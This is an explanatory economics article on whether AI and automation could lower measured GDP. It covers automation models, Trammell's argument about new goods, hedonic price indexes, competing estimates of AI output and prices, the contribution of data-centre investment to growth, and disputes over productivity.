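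The envelope argument does not rule out a fall in total welfare here, because a sole employer pays workers less than they add to output, so each lost hour of work reduces output by more than the free time is worth. With Barkan's numbers, though, total welfare still rises. Output falls from about 95 to 57, but workers are spared about 42 in effort, so output minus effort rises from roughly 53 to 57. The firm and the owners of capital gain more than this increase, and workers lose. Barkan expects that if the firm had to support the workers it laid off, it would wait to automate until doing so no longer reduced output.

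### Firms that automate too much

In Barkan's competitive model, a central planner maximizing total gain would choose the same amount of automation as the market. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a market that automates too much because workers are also customers. A firm that lays people off saves their wages, but when those people spend less, its competitors bear part of the lost sales.

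The following example uses values from one of the paper's illustrations. Seven identical firms sell to the same customers. A job costs $1 if a person does it and 30 cents if AI does, so automating it saves 70 cents. Laid-off workers recover 30 percent of their old income elsewhere, and workers spend half of their income on the seven firms' products. Each job lost to AI therefore reduces workers' income by 70 cents and the firms' combined sales by 35 cents, of which the firm that automated the job bears 5 cents. Each further job is harder to automate, and the cost of automating it rises in proportion to the share already automated, from nothing for the first job to $1 for the last.

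A firm acting alone compares the 70 cents it saves with the 5 cents of sales it loses, and automates 65 percent of its jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the 35 cents of sales they lose in total and automate only 35 percent.

| | 35 percent automated | 65 percent automated |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in profit per original job, compared with no automation | 6.1 cents | 1.6 cents |
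| Workers' income per original job | 75.5 cents | 54.5 cents |

Both owners and workers would be better off at 35 percent. But every firm does better by automating more, whatever the others do, so talking about the problem doesn't solve it. In general the excess is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, where ℓ is the sales lost per automated job, N is the number of firms and k measures how quickly automation gets harder. A monopolist bears the whole loss, so it doesn't automate too much. With very many firms, the numbers above give an automation rate of 70 percent, twice the efficient rate.

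Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that lower wages or new competitors would not remove the excess automation. A universal basic income would support people, but neither it nor a tax on profits would change how much each firm chooses to automate. A tax on each automated job would remove the excess if it equaled the damage to other firms, here 30 cents. If laid-off workers move to better-paid jobs, firms instead automate too little, because each firm's automation creates customers for its rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think past layoffs suggest that workers earn less afterward, but they acknowledge that job losses on the scale their argument requires have not yet happened.

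Although the paper is about economic damage, the seven firms in its basic model produce as much as before, because a job yields the same output whether a person or AI does it. Spending falls, and the price falls with it. Measured with an accurate price index, real output would be flat and nominal output would be lower. Customers from outside the industry get more for their money, but the paper's calculation of losses omits this gain. The paper's argument is therefore about wages and profits, and it does not support a claim that automation reduces real GDP.

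### Slumps and lost capital

Real output does fall in a related model by Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. Workers spend everything they earn, while the rich, who own the capital, save much of their income. Automation raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent, which shifts income from workers to the rich and reduces spending. Firms sell less, so they also invest less and lay off workers.

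If the central bank keeps the real interest rate unchanged, total income from capital stays the same. Capital's share of output rises from 40 to 43 percent, so output must fall to 40/43 of its old level, a drop of 7 percent. With full employment and the investment that would follow, the same technology would have raised output by 10 percent.

The unemployed in this slump want to work at the going wage. They gain free time, but it is worth less to them than the pay they lost, so the fall in GDP does mean people are worse off. The central bank can prevent the slump by setting interest rates to keep everyone employed. Output then rises, though inflation is higher for a while. Workers' consumption falls at first, because their share of income shrinks before the economy has built the capital to use the new technology fully, but it later rises above its old level. Fornaro and Wolf call their numbers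 highly speculative and don't predict a slump.

Automation can also do lasting harm without any shortage of spending. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) compares two scenarios in a model where prices adjust freely. In the first, automation makes existing equipment obsolete, low-skilled workers lose much of their paid work and find it harder to move up, and much of the profit goes to owners outside the country's households. Consumption and the capital stock end up lower than they would be without automation. In the second, productivity gains are larger, less equipment becomes obsolete, and ownership is broader. Output, consumption and capital all rise.

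The bad scenario is a stress test that roughly triples the rate at which capital wears out, from 6 to about 18 percent. GDP includes spending to replace worn-out capital, so consumption is a better guide to how households fare in this case. Bayraktar's rough comparison with American data puts the current economy near the boundary between the two scenarios.

### Slower measured growth after full automation

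None of these models would explain why GDP might grow slowly while enormous technical progress benefits everyone. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that this could happen even with perfect statistics, because of how real GDP growth combines different products. He had earlier illustrated this with a two-good economy.

At first people have only good 1, and they produce 2 percent more of it each year. Each time the quantity of good 1 doubles, an extra unit is worth half as much. In year 0 a new technology automates all production and also makes good 2 possible. An extra unit of good 2 is worth the same however much people have. Welfare is ln x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of the two goods. In year 0 people have one unit of good 1, so an extra unit of either good is worth the same to them.

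| Period | What changes | What people buy | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | Productivity in good 1 grows 2% a year | Only good 1 | 2% |
| Years 0 to 14 | Productivity in both goods grows 30% a year | One unit of good 1 and a growing amount of good 2, reaching 66 | 30% |
| After year 14 | Productivity in good 1 grows 100% a year and in good 2 stops growing | 66 units of good 2 and rapidly growing amounts of good 1 | 1.5% |

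From year 0 to year 14, people put all their extra capacity into good 2, because more of good 1 would be worth less to them. By year 14 they spend only 1/67 of their budget on good 1. Its quantity then grows by 100 percent a year, but chain weighting multiplies that growth by its share of spending, so it adds only about 1.5 percentage points to measured growth. The share never rises again, because the value of an extra unit falls exactly as fast as the quantity rises.

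GDP now grows more slowly than it did before automation. If nobody had invented good 2, GDP would be growing by 100 percent a year. But people are better off with good 2 than without it, and their welfare is improving faster than it did before automation. A year's progress is now worth 1 unit of good 2, compared with 0.02 units just before year 0.

In Trammell's example, the growth rate drops from 30 to 1.5 percent, but output never falls. Statisticians make no mistake in measuring it. Trammell sets the starting price of good 2 at a level where nobody buys any at first, so its introduction creates no consumer surplus. The usual criticism of how GDP treats new goods, that it misses such a surplus, therefore doesn't apply.

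### Baumol's effect

Jess Riedel replied to Trammell that this was an old idea in a new setting. The economist William Baumol had pointed out that when productivity rises quickly in some industries and slowly in others, spending tends to shift towards the slow ones, which come to determine the whole economy's growth. A string quartet takes four players as long to perform as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces many times more. The haircuts and computers in the earlier example followed the same pattern.

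Riedel rewrote the example without automation or a new good to show that neither was responsible for the slowdown. In his version, good 2 has always been available, and productivity in it has always grown more slowly than in good 1. People buy only good 1 until they have so much of it that good 2 becomes worth buying. Growth then falls gradually from the fast rate towards the slow one, with no change in technology. On this view, whether growth slows depends on what people want, and there is no particular reason for their wants to shift just when AI arrives. Riedel therefore expected very capable AI to bring rapid GDP growth, provided that at least some people keep pursuing goals they can't easily satisfy.

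Trammell accepted that the effect was essentially Baumol's but disagreed about what it implied. People who invoke Baumol against forecasts of explosive growth usually have in mind some task that only humans can do, such as making handicrafts, which invites the reply that machines may one day do everything. In Trammell's example they already do, and growth still slows because people's spending shifts to products that even machines improve slowly. He also doubted that full automation and new products would coincide by chance, since a technology powerful enough to automate everything would probably bring new products with it. Riedel objected that automation normally means making existing things more cheaply, and Trammell changed his title to say that the technology also introduces new goods.

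They still disagree about how likely this outcome is, which the example can't show. Trammell himself said at the time that he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the faster growth that automation would otherwise bring.

### Why GDP can mislead about the future and still compare countries well

In his August 2026 essay, Trammell replaced the two abstract goods with food and string quartets. Food output grows by 5 percent a year. After the string quartet is invented, the supply of performances grows by only 1 percent a year. People benefit less and less from additional food, so they spend a growing share of their money on quartets. When quartets take half of all spending, overall growth is 3 percent. In the long run it approaches 1 percent, even though food output still grows by 5 percent and people now have music as well.

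Real GDP also depends on the path an economy took to its current output. Suppose that after many years the quartets disappear. Food output has been the same throughout as if nobody had ever invented quartets, and food is once again the only good. Yet real GDP is lower than it would have been without quartets, because growth was slower while they existed and their disappearance counts as a further loss.

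If everyone has the same tastes and divides a large budget in the same proportions as a small one, real GDP growth matches growth in welfare from the goods it covers, apart from errors that statisticians could in principle fix. But rich people spend a smaller share of their income on food than poor people do, so no real economy meets both conditions.

Trammell explains why GDP nonetheless seems to work so well by describing an economy that could invent any number of goods, each slower-growing than the last. With n goods, long-run growth is 5/n percent. An economy that invents more goods is better off but grows more slowly, so GDP ranks possible futures in reverse order. Within any one future, GDP still tracks living standards well. In a given year, countries with higher GDP can afford more of whatever exists. A recession means fewer goods, and over the centuries both technology and GDP rise.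 These comparisons don't show that a future with faster growth would be better than one with slower growth.

New goods can grow quickly, as computer chips did, but Trammell gives two reasons why greater variety might still hold growth down. The same number of researchers must divide their efforts among more products, and where producers improve mainly through practice, a new product that they still make in small numbers may improve slowly. Both mechanisms are plausible, but he does not measure how strong they are.

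Trammell doesn't forecast stagnation either. In a simple model where robots can build everything, including more robots, growth is limited only by how fast they reproduce. He notes that an octopus can multiply 250,000-fold in a year and takes this as a low estimate of what is physically possible. But he sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as beaches, historical artefacts or human company, will hold growth below ten times today's rate. Overall, he puts even odds on growth peaking at no more than ten times its current rate. To track how well off people are, he prefers a measure he developed with the economist Chad Jones from interest rates and the value people place on their lives.

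### A nearly free wonder drug

The former British financial regulator Adair Turner reaches a similar conclusion by considering goods so cheap that people spend almost nothing on them, whereas in Trammell's food economy a costly new good takes over people's spending. Turner writes in Gulf Times that "the more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP". He imagines that by 2070 AI has helped to create a drug that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health. Automated factories make the drug with cheap fusion power, and it counts for almost nothing in global GDP.

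This is right about the drug's share of spending but less certain about real growth. A collapse in the drug's price when its patent expires does not necessarily lower real GDP, just as the cheaper parcel deliveries did not. How much the drug adds to real GDP depends on whether people start taking it before or after the price falls. If it makes up 5 percent of all spending while under patent and the number of doses then doubles, real GDP rises by about 5 percent. If the makers first cut the price until the drug is 0.01 percent of spending, even a tenfold increase in doses adds only about 0.1 percent, although each dose could improve health just as much.

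The drug would also reduce spending on hospitals and nursing homes by patients who no longer needed them. Hulten and Nakamura call this kind of innovation output-saving. As with the couriers, GDP would fall only if the doctors and nurses produced nothing else. People in perfect health could also work for longer if they wished, which would raise GDP.

In Trammell's model, each good in turn becomes free and unlimited, like Turner's drug, and spending moves to goods that are not yet free. He compares this to books. Anyone can read *The Canterbury Tales* online for free, so old books have in a sense already had their explosion in output, and readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. Measured growth in the model stays constant throughout, at 400 percent a year, so a steady stream of free wonder drugs is compatible with very fast GDP growth as well as with slow growth.

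Another reason Turner expects little growth from AI is that much of it will go into contests nobody wins. If opposing law firms both use AI to search every precedent, neither gains an advantage, and the same applies to rival advertisers. This could explain why heavy spending on AI would fail to raise GDP, but welfare doesn't rise in these contests either. Unlike the wonder drug, then, they are not an example of people becoming better off while output stagnates.

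## Price studies: how much improvement the statistics miss

In Trammell's example, growth slows even though statisticians measure every price correctly. In practice they mismeasure some prices, and the errors carry over into recorded growth. If spending on a product rises by 5 percent and its recorded price by 3 percent, recorded output grows by about 2 percent. But if the product also improved, and the price of the same quality rose by only 1 percent, output really grew by about 4 percent. Economists look for such errors by recalculating prices with better information about quality.

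### How statisticians adjust for quality

Statisticians count few products directly, so the recorded quantity of most products depends on the price index. The simplest kind, called a matched-model index, follows the price of each item from month to month. It works well for sugar, which doesn't change, but it can miss most of the improvement in computers, which comes with new models. If a shop replaces a $1,000 laptop with one that is twice as fast at the same price, the index stays flat because neither laptop's own price has changed.

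Statisticians usually account for quality improvements with hedonic adjustment, which treats a product as a bundle of characteristics. They compare many models of the product to estimate how much buyers pay for each characteristic. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) gives the example of vacuum cleaners. If 10 percent more suction usually adds $10 to the price, a vacuum cleaner that gains 10 percent more suction and costs $10 more has not really become more expensive.

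With enough data, statisticians can estimate the whole index from one equation:

log price = constant + β × quality + month effect

Here β is how much the log price rises with each extra unit of quality. The month effect is how far the price of a product of the same quality has moved since the first month, so the month effects form the price index.

Conversable Economist notes that the American consumer price index for computers and related goods, which holds characteristics constant, fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. Shoppers did not pay three-quarters less, because few people in 2018 wanted a 2005 computer.

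Hedonic adjustment used to depend on a short list of measurable features. Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2023), in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, used AI to extract features from the text and images on Amazon's clothing pages. Those features explained 80 to 90 percent of the variation in price among clothes the model was not trained on. But the method only picks up improvements that buyers pay extra for.

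### Why services are harder

SemiAnalysis notes that over six centuries the price of a screw fell by more than 99 percent while the quantity rose about 10-billion-fold. Real GDP can record this as growth because screws can be counted. Legal advice has no comparable unit, so statisticians use lawyers' revenue and surveys of what firms charge.

Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and needs ten hours to draft a contract. With AI she needs two, so the client pays $600 instead of $3,000. An index based on the hourly fee shows no change in price, so statisticians conclude that the lawyer's output fell by 80 percent. An index of the price of a standard contract would show an 80 percent price cut, so measured output would not change. Statisticians who use the hourly fee miss the price cut, as they did in the delivery example.

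SemiAnalysis's example of a simple will shows how such an error builds up. If lawyers write 1,000 wills a year at $400 each, they take in $400,000. If the price falls to $150, they take in $150,000 for the same number of wills. Dividing that by the official price index for legal services, which rose 4.6-fold, gives about $33,000 at the original prices. The recorded output of wills therefore falls by 92 percent, although lawyers still write 1,000 of them. At 50 cents each, they take in $500, and the wills almost disappear from the figures.

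This calculation covers only wills. The official index covers all legal services, and courtroom work may really have become much more expensive. SemiAnalysis describes the index as effectively a measure of lawyers' employment costs, but the price of one document can't establish that.

A change in the mix of work can also distort measured prices. If a firm bills equal hours by junior lawyers at $200 an hour and partners at $600, its average fee is $400. If AI then takes over the junior lawyers' work, the average rises to $600, although the firm hasn't raised any fee. An index that follows each fee separately avoids this error. American statisticians had also extended their producer price indexes to more than 70 percent of the service sector by 2009. But an index can cover an industry without measuring whether an hour of its work achieves more than it used to.

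### Light, mobile phones and Sears catalogues

William Nordhaus (1996) avoided the problem of changing products in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* by pricing the light that people got from candles, oil lamps and bulbs. He measured light in lumen-hours, which combine brightness and time, and estimated that 1,000 lumen-hours cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about a tenth of a cent in 1992. Conventional indexes followed the prices of lamps and fuels and largely missed the gains in efficiency. Nordhaus concluded that they had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Lighting is a favourable case for this method because buyers want light, which can be measured physically.

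A product with no predecessor needs a different method. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated a demand curve for mobile phones and found the price at which nobody would buy one. He then treated the phone's arrival as a price cut from that level. In the earlier ferry example, nobody would cross at a fare above $10, so opening a ferry at $6 would count as a cut from $10 to $6.

Hausman found that the American price index for telecommunications overstated inflation by roughly 2.3 percentage points a year because statisticians were slow to include mobile phones (reported in Korinek and McKelvey, 2026, *Measuring the AI Economy*). That is a large error for one industry, but if telecommunications made up 2 percent of spending, it would raise measured overall inflation by only about 0.05 points. Hausman's estimate also depends on the shape of the demand curve at prices nobody ever paid.

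Verónica Bäcker-Peral and Benjamin Wittenbrink of MIT applied hedonic adjustment to consumer goods as a whole, using 5.1 million listings in Sears mail-order catalogues from 1900 to 1990. They used large language models to extract product information from the listings, then estimated prices from numerical representations of the descriptions. Their abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Cataloging Growth* (2026), reports that American goods consumption grew 39-fold over the period, or 4.2 percent a year, compared with 10.3-fold, or 2.6 percent a year, on standard indexes.

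In one example, $5.98 bought a plaid gingham dress in 1922, a more intricate dress of silk and wool with embroidered sleeves in 1925, and an even more ornate all-silk dress in 1928. A price index that treated these as the same item would show no change, although the customer got a better dress each time.

Gordon's older study of the same catalogues, *Apparel Prices 1914-93 and the Hulten/Brueghel Paradox*, reached a very different result for dresses. Using more than 16,000 observations, it found that hedonic prices for women's dresses rose much faster than matched-model prices. Sellers seem to have raised prices when they changed styles, and a matched-model index misses those increases. The newer study covers far more goods and describes them in much more detail, but the disagreement over dresses shows that quality adjustment does not always lower measured inflation.

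Gordon also raised a general objection to large corrections: extended far enough into the past, they imply that people consumed impossibly little. Extending the Sears study's gap of about 1.5 percentage points a year from 1900 back to 1700 would divide the estimate of consumption in 1700 by a further 19. Either the error was smaller in earlier centuries or it was sometimes in the opposite direction.

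For housing, the statistics understated inflation rather than overstating it. Lyons, Shertzer and Gray (2026), in *Rental Prices and the Cost of Living in the United States, 1914–2006*, found that housing costs rose 28.4-fold, compared with 10.7-fold in the existing rent series. Their correction raises estimated average inflation from 3.3 to 3.6 percent a year, so real incomes grew more slowly than the old index implied.

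Costa (2001) used household budgets to check price indexes. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food, so a falling share can indicate growth that the price index missed. She concluded that official figures underestimated income growth in the 1920s, 1930s and 1970s. Her results for the 1920s and 1930s fit the Sears study, in which the gap was largest before the Second World War.

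These findings are not evidence that real GDP has fallen. Even the old index shows goods consumption growing tenfold, and the new one adds growth that statisticians missed. A constant error also can't explain a slowdown, because an index that overstates inflation by 1.5 points every year lowers measured growth by the same amount each year. Korinek and McKelvey accept the conclusion of earlier studies by Byrne and colleagues and by Syverson that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the recent productivity slowdown.

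### Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI output

Korinek and McKelvey estimate how fast American AI output grew, adjusted for quality. They first work out how many hours AI chips ran from data centres' electricity use, the mix of chips and the power each chip draws. They then multiply the hours for each type of chip by the cost of renting it. By this measure, the United States used AI computing worth $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. These figures estimate what the computing would have cost to rent, not what anyone paid.

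Companies use some of this computing for inference (running finished models to answer requests) and the rest for training and research. They publish little about the split, so Korinek and McKelvey assume it is even.

The price index for inference tracks the cheapest model in each performance tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Sellers charge by the token, roughly a word fragment. The price per token for a given level of performance fell by about 97 percent a year, so each year a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. But answers also became 2.2 times as long each year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives a 16-fold annual gain in answers per dollar, equivalent to a 94 percent fall in price.

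| 2025 | Inference | Training and research |
|---|---|---|
| Value of computing | $110 billion | $110 billion |
| Growth before the quality adjustment | Spending up 2.4-fold | Physical computing up 3.1-fold |
| Quality adjustment | A dollar buys 16 times as much | Each unit of computing achieves almost 3 times as much |
| Quality-adjusted growth | 3,754% | 788% |

The average of the two growth rates is 2,271 percent. The averaging formula in the American national accounts would give about 1,750 percent, because it puts less weight on output whose price has collapsed. Either way, most of the growth comes from the quality adjustments.

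### How fast AI prices are really falling

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that prices fell much more slowly. He combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, a matched-model index of prices per token fell by 7 percent a year, while his main hedonic index fell by about 40 percent a year. His other treatments of the data give falls of 29 to 59 percent.

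Average list prices rose slightly over those months. The hedonic index fell because new models offered more capability at similar prices. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall.

Korinek and McKelvey's result depends heavily on whether the price per token fell by 97 or 40 percent. If it had fallen by 40 percent and everything else in their calculation stayed the same, each answer would have become about a third more expensive because answers got longer. Inference output would then have grown by about 80 percent in 2025, instead of 3,754 percent. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of completing a task fell, though he had little data on tasks.

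The estimates differ partly because the indexes track different things. Korinek and McKelvey track the cheapest model in each tier, whereas Zhu gives listed models equal weight regardless of use. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu also weighted prices by use. The weighted index fell by about 95 percent a year, close to Korinek and McKelvey's figure, while the unweighted index for the same models fell by 86 percent. GDP price indexes weight products by spending, so this result lends some support to the faster estimate, although it covers only one marketplace.

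Benchmarks are a weak foundation for either estimate. A model may score well on a test because its training data included the questions. Zhu found patterns consistent with such leaks in six of the nine main benchmarks he could check. Dropping the six barely changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the index it reduced the estimated annual price decline from 59 to 32 percent. Statisticians need to know how much better one model is than another to build a price index, so a stable ranking isn't enough.

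A real gain on a benchmark may be worth little to users. For example, a model that can solve harder mathematics problems may not write a better letter to a landlord. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value remains uncertain, and point out that people use overpowered models for simple jobs. Conversable Economist adds that beyond some point users may benefit less and less from extra speed and power.

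### AI as an input to other products

Another objection is that businesses use much of AI to produce other goods and services. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) see more efficient workplaces as one of AI's most significant promises, and AI used this way is an intermediate purchase. Korinek and McKelvey agree that standard accounts treat most AI production as intermediate.

Suppose an insurer sells $100 million of policies in each of two years and spends $10 million a year on AI. In the second year the AI becomes twice as good at no extra cost, but the policies stay the same.

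| Real value added in the second year | Without quality adjustment | With quality adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | $10 million | $20 million |
| Insurer | $90 million | $80 million |
| Total contribution to GDP | $100 million | $100 million |

The adjustment doubles the AI company's output, but it also doubles the amount of AI that the insurer uses, so the total doesn't change. If better AI lets the insurer settle claims in a day instead of a month, customers do gain. Statisticians would have to record that gain in the price index for insurance, where it is much harder to see than a falling price per token.

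The objection is weaker when AI is sold to final buyers. Household subscriptions count as consumption, and the national accounts count research and development as investment, including at least part of what companies spend on training models. A better price index for either would change real GDP directly.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the improvements they measure had passed directly into final output, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They call this an upper bound and do not claim that AI is distorting the headline figures much today. Federal Reserve staff also find little effect so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and attribute the recent pickup in productivity mainly to factors that predate generative AI.

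Korinek and McKelvey expect the statistics to miss more output if AI replaces workers. Computers and the internet mostly made people more productive, which limited how much could be missed. That limit would weaken if AI could do the work alone.

### Better price indexes or a new GDP

If the problem is a faulty price index, statisticians can correct it without replacing GDP. The accounts already record what people pay for AI, and a better index would divide that spending more accurately into price and quantity. Korinek and McKelvey say statisticians could include their adjustments in conventional GDP this way without reorganising the accounts.

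Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes experimental software price indexes that use benchmark scores and reliability data. They are most clearly needed when a company adds AI to its office software without changing the price, because an index that follows the sticker price shows no change even though the software has improved. According to Zhu, American statisticians still use matched models without hedonic adjustment for software in the consumer price index. His findings on leaked test questions suggest that statisticians should not simply replace the current method with an index based on public benchmarks.

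Korinek and McKelvey also propose a separate "AI GDP" to supplement the existing accounts. It treats AI as an island that imports electricity and labour from people and exports answers to them. The island's GDP was about $251 billion in 2025, with real growth of 2,658 percent. This measure would help governments track the industry's size, for instance if they wanted to tax it. But the island's real growth depends on the same disputed price indexes, so a separate account doesn't settle how much output the existing accounts miss.

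A better price index would still miss much of the value users get from free AI tools, as well as work that has moved outside the production boundary.

### Measuring tasks and outcomes

Coyle and Poquiz argue that statisticians also need information that prices don't contain. They compare AI with the steam engine. Tables of what industries bought and sold would have shown the textile industry buying more engines and selling more cotton, but not the rise of the factory. Statisticians would have had to count factories and urban textile workers to see that.

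Coyle and Poquiz first propose collecting data on tasks as well as jobs. A newspaper might use AI to write routine articles and keep a smaller team of editors to check them. Employment statistics would show fewer people in the category for journalists and editors, but not that those who remained were doing different work. Coyle and Poquiz suggest asking workers in regular surveys which tasks they do, how long each takes and what technology they use. Firms could also report how long a piece of work takes.

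These data would show where AI saves time and whether workers or machines do a task, but would not by themselves give the value of the output. If a lawyer spends two hours on a contract instead of ten, statisticians still need to know whether the new contract is as good as the old one.

Coyle and Poquiz find virtually no work in official statistics on measuring how AI improves services. They recommend measuring outcomes, which matters most in public services, whose output statisticians often value at cost. In health care, statisticians could look at the accuracy of diagnoses, and in consumer services at customer ratings and performance tests. Coyle and Poquiz also suggest collecting logs of individual prices, because AI makes it easier for companies to charge each customer a different amount, which leaves no single price to follow.

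Adjusting output for outcomes is also difficult. A hospital that uses AI to read scans might miss fewer tumours, but it might also be treating younger patients than before. Statisticians would have to separate the two effects, then decide how much an earlier diagnosis should count relative to a hip operation, before they could add either to real output.

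## Observed data: whether output has fallen and who has gained

No one has shown that automation has reduced any country's GDP. In the United States, where companies are spending most heavily on AI, output is growing. In the third quarter of 2026, real GDP rose at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter, and nominal GDP rose at an annual rate of 6.2 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

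Quarterly figures fluctuate, and a month earlier BEA had put third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent. Comparisons with the previous year are steadier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that businesses outside farming produced 2.6 percent more than a year before, using 0.2 percent more hours of work. Output per hour, or labour productivity, therefore rose by 2.4 percent. In Barkan's models, automation lowers output because people stop working. American businesses have barely added hours over the past year, but nothing suggests that this has reduced their output.

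### How much growth comes from building data centres

GDP counts servers, software and data centres as investment. Many of the servers are imported, and statisticians subtract imports from GDP because another country produced them. If a company builds a data centre for $100 million and spends $60 million of that on imported servers, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and GDP rises by $40 million.

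Estimates of AI's share of growth vary widely, mostly because of imports. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025, without subtracting imports. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI contributed almost nothing over the whole year, according to Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year*. For 2026, Knightley (2026) tried several definitions in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth*, written for the bank ING. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), at the Federal Reserve, estimated in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that AI contributed 0.73 percentage points of the first quarter's 2.1 percent growth, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

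| Estimate | Period | AI-related share of growth | Imports subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | 92% | No |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | About zero | Yes |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 35% | Yes |
| Knightley, all information processing | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 50% | No |
| Knightley, computers and software | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% | No |
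| Knightley, computers and software | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 36% | Yes |

AI investment's contribution to growth may have been close to zero again in the third quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes part of the upward revision in growth to AI investment. But BEA also revised imports up, and Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment and imports were about equal, so they roughly cancelled out. That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic.

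The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so all of these estimates rely on broader categories. Spending on computers includes ordinary office machines, and the figures that Soto and colleagues use for power facilities include electricity for factories unrelated to AI.

Even an exact figure would not show how much GDP would have grown without AI, because some of the builders and money would have gone to other projects. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that in the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent while home building shrank at 3.3 percent. Rainey thinks data centres displaced housing. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, adds that investment in all other structures has been falling since the start of 2025 and that businesses in several regions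 can't find construction workers.

Building a data centre also doesn't make households better off until they benefit from its services. So far the American figures mostly measure the cost of AI, and they would look much the same if the investment turned out to be wasted.

### The dispute over productivity

If AI were already helping people produce more, American labour productivity should be growing faster. It has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. But the improvement began before chatbots were widely used, and it has only returned growth to about its average since 1947, which is 2.2 percent a year.

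In *What is the impact of AI on productivity*, the economist Alex Imas (2026) first concluded that AI's gains had not yet reached the national figures. He changed his mind in March 2026, after a large upward revision, and noted that Furman had done the same. But in a July interview for Feng's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?", 2026), Furman said that AI may have added only about half a percentage point in total since 2019, a period in which American productivity rose by roughly 14 percent.

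In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD disputes even that. He calculates that the growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more equipment and more work can't explain. He finds that total factor productivity fell in 2026, though he doesn't blame AI. Federal Reserve research, summarised in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026), similarly credits much of the recent improvement to higher investment and heavier use of existing equipment and labour.

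Comparing industries gives a little evidence about AI's effect on productivity. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy. Soto and colleagues group industries by how much of their work AI could affect, and also find faster growth in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services. But the gap between the groups has stayed fairly stable, when it should have widened if AI had caused it.

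Experiments find large gains on particular tasks. Imas cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents who resolved 14 to 15 percent more problems per hour with an AI assistant. Such gains add little to national output while few people use the tools intensively. Baily, Byrne and colleagues report in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that about 17 percent of American firms used AI in March 2026 and that 13 percent of workers used it daily at the end of 2025. Furman thinks perhaps one firm in ten has worked out how to gain much from it. Other firms have hired people to experiment with AI but have gained little, which lowers their productivity for now.

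Economists therefore disagree about whether AI has raised American productivity slightly or not measurably. Neither side claims that it has reduced GDP.

### Older industries whose sales fell while use grew

Recorded sales have fallen sharply in individual industries while people used more of what those industries provided. Photography is the clearest case. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist at the time, estimated that people took 80 billion photographs in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2015, 20 times as many. The cost of each fell from about 50 cents for film and developing to almost nothing. At those prices, annual spending fell by about $40 billion. Kodak, the largest film maker, filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

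The benefit rose less than 20-fold, because people value the tenth photo of a meal less than a holiday photo that cost 50 cents. Some of the spending also stayed in GDP, which counts purchases of phones with cameras.

The revenue of American record companies and their distributors fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $6.7 billion in 2014, according to their trade association, although people could listen to far more music. Part of the fall came from illegal copying, which was a loss to musicians and record companies rather than a saving in production. Some listeners also bought single songs instead of whole albums. Streaming subscriptions later raised revenue to about $17 billion in 2023, still about a third below the 1999 level after adjusting for inflation.

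Encyclopaedia Britannica sold 120,000 printed sets in the United States in 1990, its best year, and stopped printing in 2012. Wikipedia gave readers a much larger encyclopedia for free, written by volunteers whose work lies outside the production boundary. But Wikipedia started in 2001, after cheap CD-ROM encyclopedias had already taken most of Britannica's customers. Because those discs were ordinary products, statisticians could in principle have recorded them as a large price cut.

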